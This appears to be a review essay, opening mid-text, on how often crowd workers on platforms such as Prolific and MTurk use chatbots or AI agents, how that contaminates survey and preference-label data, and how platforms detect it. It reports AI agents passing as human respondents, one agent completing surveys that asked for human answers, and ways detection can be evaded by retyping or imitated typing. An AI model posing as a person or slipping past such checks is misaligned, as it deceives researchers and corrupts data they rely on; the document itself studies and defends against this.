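Prolific funded this study and built the detection tool, and the lead author works there. Westwood, who had declined to collaborate, objects that outsiders cannot test the tool. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by five known agents and none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the false positive rate could still be 2% or 3%, so every detection outside MTurk could be a mistake. The trial also doesn't show whether the tool would catch agents designed to evade it.

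*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. On seven online platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for agents, compared with 2.4% of the people who took the tests in person to validate them. Some of the difference from the Prolific-funded study may come from people who used a chatbot. One test was a task that is easy for models and hard for people, so someone who pasted it into ChatGPT could have failed without running an agent. Both studies found large differences between platforms, with few signs of agents on some.

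Rilla and colleagues argue that these counts are a poor guide to the future, because free AI agents that run on a person's own computer have removed much of the cost that kept people from using agents.

### ChatGPT histories linked to survey records

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied 408 Prolific workers who had donated their ChatGPT histories for an earlier study and then also shared their Prolific records. The researchers therefore did not have to infer AI use from text or typing. The workers lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and used ChatGPT at least once a week. Their Prolific records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

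The researchers found 12,564 submissions, or 1.8% of the total, during which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message. They then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any content for an answer. Help with understanding the instructions or polishing the worker's own answer did not count. The model classified 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% of the total, as assisted.

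GPT-5.6 Luna's labels matched a human coder's for 88% of a random sample of 100 submissions with overlapping messages. Its mistakes cannot change the overall result much, because the share would be only 1.8% even if every overlapping conversation had supplied an answer.

Yet 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. The two figures are compatible because the workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. A worker with a 1-in-1,000 chance of using ChatGPT on each submission would have an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750 submissions. Only 13.5% of the workers used it on 2% or more of their submissions.

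The 21 workers with the most assisted submissions, about 5% of the group, made 64% of all assisted submissions. Without these workers, the overall rate would have been 0.4%. But the published numbers imply that even they had help on only about 5% or 6% of their own submissions.

Most of the help was also brief. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker sent ChatGPT just one message. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, and the researchers found no increase in use over the three years.

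AI use had almost no effect on payment. Of the submissions that researchers approved or rejected, they approved 99.6% of those done with AI help and 99.7% of the rest. In 60 cases, the conversation showed that the study prohibited AI, and the researchers paid all 60 workers. The researchers may not have noticed the AI use, or may have suspected it without being able to prove it.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help with a study. The others received lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so they could admit AI use without revealing it individually. Only some lists included a statement about using AI, and the difference in average counts between lists with and without it gave an estimate of how many people had used AI. That estimate was 14%, not clearly different from the 11% who admitted it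 directly.

### Limits of the 1% estimate

The linked histories cover only ChatGPT, so they don't show help from other services such as Claude or Gemini. About three-quarters of the 408 workers said they used another AI service more than once a month. If those services helped with as many submissions as ChatGPT did, and none of the submissions overlapped, the rate of AI-assisted submissions would double to 2%.

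Other choices raise the estimate. For example, the researchers studied only weekly ChatGPT users, who made up about 63% of the workers in their survey. If nobody else used AI, the rate for Prolific as a whole would be about 0.6%.

The workers were also volunteers, and people who often break the rules may be less willing to share their records. Workers who shared their ChatGPT histories but not their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who shared both, which is mildly reassuring. The researchers collected the ChatGPT histories months before asking for the Prolific records, so workers could not have avoided ChatGPT because they expected the comparison.

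The 712,930 submissions include some that workers abandoned or that ended after a few screening questions. These gave workers fewer opportunities to use a chatbot, so the rate among completed studies may be somewhat higher than 1%. Prolific is one of the better platforms, so the result should not be applied to MTurk.

### How 1% and 33% can both be right

The estimates measure different things:

| Source | Platform and period | Evidence | Share |
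|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | Classifier, one summarizing task | 33% to 46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Classifier, the same task | 33% to 35% |
| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Prolific, summer 2025 | Pasting and self-report, one survey | 8% |
| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | MTurk, summer 2025 | Pasting and self-report, the same survey | 83.7% |
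| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, summer 2025 | Keystrokes, three studies | About 9% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Nine platforms other than MTurk | Check for agents | At most 1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven platforms | Tests for agents | 6% to 41% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022 to 2026 | ChatGPT histories, all kinds of study | 1.0% of submissions |

The rate for a whole platform is an average over all its tasks, weighted by how common they are. An invented mix shows how a high rate on one kind of task can disappear in that average:

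| Kind of task | Share of all submissions | Share with AI help | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long writing task | 1% | 33% | 0.33% |
| Survey with several open questions | 4% | 9% | 0.36% |
| Mostly clicking | 95% | 0.33% | 0.31% |
| All tasks | 100% | | 1.0% |

Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, also concludes that AI use varies with the type of study and puts it at nearly one-third for text-heavy crowd work.

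The 9% rate for surveys with open questions is harder to reconcile with the 1% rate than the 33% rate is. If such surveys made up 20% of submissions instead of 4%, they alone would bring the total to 1.8%. In that case, either the linked histories miss a lot of AI use, or the keystroke studies used questions that were unusually tempting to answer with AI.

A company that collects feedback data should therefore not assume that its own rate is 1%. Writing a sample answer for a chatbot resembles the summarizing task, and expert work is often long and well paid, like the tasks on which the Prolific workers used ChatGPT most. Workers who choose between two answers have to read both before clicking, which may be tedious enough to make a chatbot attractive.

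### What AI help does to the answers

AI help can make answers look better. In the summarizing experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries the classifier flagged kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. The flagged summaries were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of uniformity, compared with 27%. They might satisfy a developer who wants only accurate summaries, but not one who wants to know how people summarize.

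The participants whom Asher and colleagues flagged also scored higher than the rest, by up to 1.5 standard deviations. But their answers to related questionnaire items were less consistent, and they were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. A company that gives more work to its highest scorers could end up favoring people who use chatbots.

In an experiment, AI help can also hide a real effect. If the assisted participants do not respond to the treatment at all, the measured effect is:

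measured effect = (1 − assisted share) × true effect

If the true effect is 0.40 standard deviations and 10% of answers are AI-assisted, the measured effect is 0.36. A researcher would need about 23% more participants to detect it equally well. In Asher and colleagues' simulations, the number of participants needed rose by up to 30%, perhaps because AI-assisted answers also vary differently from human ones.

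The bias can also go the other way. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2026 projection by Westwood and Samuel Frederick in which a 4.4% rate of AI assistance inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire or analysis, and apparently did not apply routine quality checks before calculating how many respondents to flag.

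On sensitive subjects, chatbot-written answers can hide the attitudes a researcher wants to measure. Stanford GSB describes a comparison of chatbot answers with human answers from before ChatGPT. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and used more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A company that used chatbot-assisted answers to learn how people talk about these groups would underestimate how hostile people are toward them.

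### Ratings and comparisons

The linked histories show that workers also use AI for ratings and other answers that contain no prose. In 53% of the assisted submissions, AI helped with a choice, a rating or another answer from a limited range, and in 57% it helped with free text (some had both). About 55% of the assisted submissions involved something subjective or personal, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation.

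A label can also be bad without coming from a model. *A Penny for Your Prompts* reports that only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots answered the question easily, so many of the suspected users had probably pasted in chatbot text for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. A company that finds machine-generated explanations in a worker's feedback should therefore distrust the ratings as well, but it will not know whether the worker took them from a chatbot or chose them without reading.

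The difference matters for training. Random clicks weaken a real preference but do not create a new one. A chatbot's preferences are systematic, and they do not cancel out when many workers use the same chatbot. They shift the overall result in proportion to their share of the labels, just as bogus respondents shift a poll. Suppose that people have no preference between longer and shorter answers, but a chatbot picks the longer one 80% of the time. Suppose also that three workers label each pair and the majority decides. The effects of hidden chatbot labels would be:

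| Share of labels from a chatbot | Labels that favor the longer answer | Pairs where chatbot labels form the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 0.03% |
| 9% | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| 33% | 59.9% | 25% |

If the rate of AI use is 1%, the damage is negligible, and a majority vote almost eliminates cases where chatbot answers determine the result. At 33%, the vote offers little protection, and training would teach the model to write longer answers that people do not want. Checking agreement between workers would not expose the problem, because two workers who consult the same chatbot may agree more often than two who think for themselves.

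These calculations assume that all workers use AI equally, but a few people account for most of the use, so many datasets could be nearly clean and a few badly contaminated. A project with 20 randomly chosen workers would have about a 65% chance of including someone from the heaviest-using 5%. If that person used a chatbot throughout and did half of the labelling, half of the labels would come from the chatbot, whatever the platform's average.

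### Labels that developers knowingly get from a model

Developers also deliberately use models to compare answers, often according to written rules. Training on the resulting labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Such a label may be identical to one that a worker secretly got from a chatbot, but, as with synthetic text, the developer knows where it came from. If the model turns out to favor long answers, the developer can change the instructions and relabel everything.

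When annotators secretly use AI, the developer pays a person's wage for labels it could have got much more cheaply from a model, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out. It also loses its means of checking the labels it openly gets from models, which it normally compares with human ones. Suppose a model agrees with people on 70% of comparisons. If 20% of the supposedly human labels secretly come from the same model, and it always makes the same choice when given the same comparison, the measured agreement will be 76%, and the developer will trust the model more than it should.

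Openly labelled AI feedback still has the model's biases, so even a developer that uses it for most of its training needs some labels that it knows came from people. Collecting the whole dataset under supervision would be too expensive, but the developer could do so for this smaller set.

### Requests and obstacles

The simplest remedy is to ask workers not to use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this on 720 Prolific workers, along with two obstacles. They either showed the abstract as an image, so that workers could not copy its text, or disabled copying and pasting. The classifier gave these estimates of AI use:

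| | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use AI, combined with either obstacle, reduced AI use by a little over 40%. Asking them to use their own words had no clear effect by itself. Showing the text as an image would probably help less today, because a worker can give a chatbot a screenshot.

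Summaries from workers who received the direct request contained fewer of the essential keywords, even among summaries the classifier labeled human-written. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro suggest in the version published in 2025 that these workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI use on Prolific fell from four of 50 participants to none after participants were asked not to use AI and promised not to. The groups were too small to show that the request caused the drop. A request did stop some AI agents. When the survey included a request for human answers, Claude's browser agent refused it in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity's completed it in seven of 30. A user could switch to an agent that ignores the request, but adding one to a survey takes almost no effort.

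Blocking paste worked poorly on MTurk. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of participants still used a language model. Another 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. Keystroke data was missing for 14% of participants, possibly because they had disabled the script that blocked pasting.

Blocking paste also prevents researchers from seeing who would have pasted, so Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it. This seems the better choice for a company that can discard suspicious answers later.

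### Keystroke logs and other traces

Keystroke logs work because most people who use a chatbot don't bother to hide it. The logs won't detect a worker who retypes the chatbot's answer, and an AI agent can imitate typing. But retyping takes time, which removes some of the benefit of cheating. The logs also record what people delete and how they work, so a company should tell workers about them.

When answers consist of clicks, a researcher can record when a worker leaves the page. Suspected AI users in *A Penny for Your Prompts* left the page more often, but many honest participants also left it, and some suspected users did not. These records also would not show a worker consulting a chatbot on a phone.

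Completion time is not a reliable sign either. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro report that workers who admitted using a model spent 22% less time on the summarizing task. In the drone survey, suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Open questions with many possible answers can help detect AI use. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Among 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. A single such answer doesn't prove that someone used AI, since some people would like to meet Turing, but it can add to other evidence.

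AI use is also easier to detect from all of a respondent's answers together than from each one alone. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* compares four behavioral cues across all the answers from one respondent. On surveys that agents completed, this raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75, which is still too low to justify withholding payment.

### Vetting workers across tasks

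Because so few workers account for most AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker from many studies. By their numbers, one of the heaviest users might use AI on 5.5% of submissions. A researcher who sees one submission from that worker will probably see an unassisted one, but among 50 submissions there is a 94% chance that at least one is assisted.

As with agent checks, a platform should wait for repeated flags before it acts against a worker. Prolific says its check for AI-written free text has a false positive rate of 0.6%, and that 98.7% of its flags were correct in testing. The 98.7% figure depends on how common AI use is. If 1% of 10,000 submissions were AI-assisted and the check caught all 100, it would also wrongly flag about 59 others, so 37% of its flags would be wrong. If 9% were AI-assisted, about 6% of its flags would be wrong.

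A researcher without access to a platform's records can do this vetting on a small scale. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting many people for a first study and limiting the main study to those who gave good data. For feedback data, the first round should include keystroke logs or a supervised task, because a company that selected workers only by the quality of their answers could select the people who use chatbots most skilfully.

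### Guarantees and the companies that sell them

Much of the evidence about detection comes from companies that sell access to respondents. CloudResearch promotes its agent detection as part of Engage, a survey platform it sells. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), uses the ten-platform study to argue for panels like Prolific's. He reports that a respondent who met a strict quality standard cost $8.26 on such panels and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell respondents from many suppliers. The difference may well be real, but Prolific's researchers helped choose the quality measures.

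Prolific also guarantees human participants. According to its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, a customer gets back double the cost of any submission that an AI agent completed, as credit for future studies. But Prolific accepts only its own agent check as proof, so if an agent gets past that check, the customer receives nothing, even with other evidence. Payouts therefore depend on how many agents Prolific detects, and it would owe nothing if its check missed them all.

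The guarantee also excludes people who paste answers from a chatbot, who seem to be much more common on Prolific than agents. Prolific has a separate check for pasted answers, but it covers only free-text questions. Studies built with Prolific's AI Task Builder can qualify, so some companies that collect training data could claim credit under the guarantee for an agent's ratings, but not for ratings that a person copied from ChatGPT.
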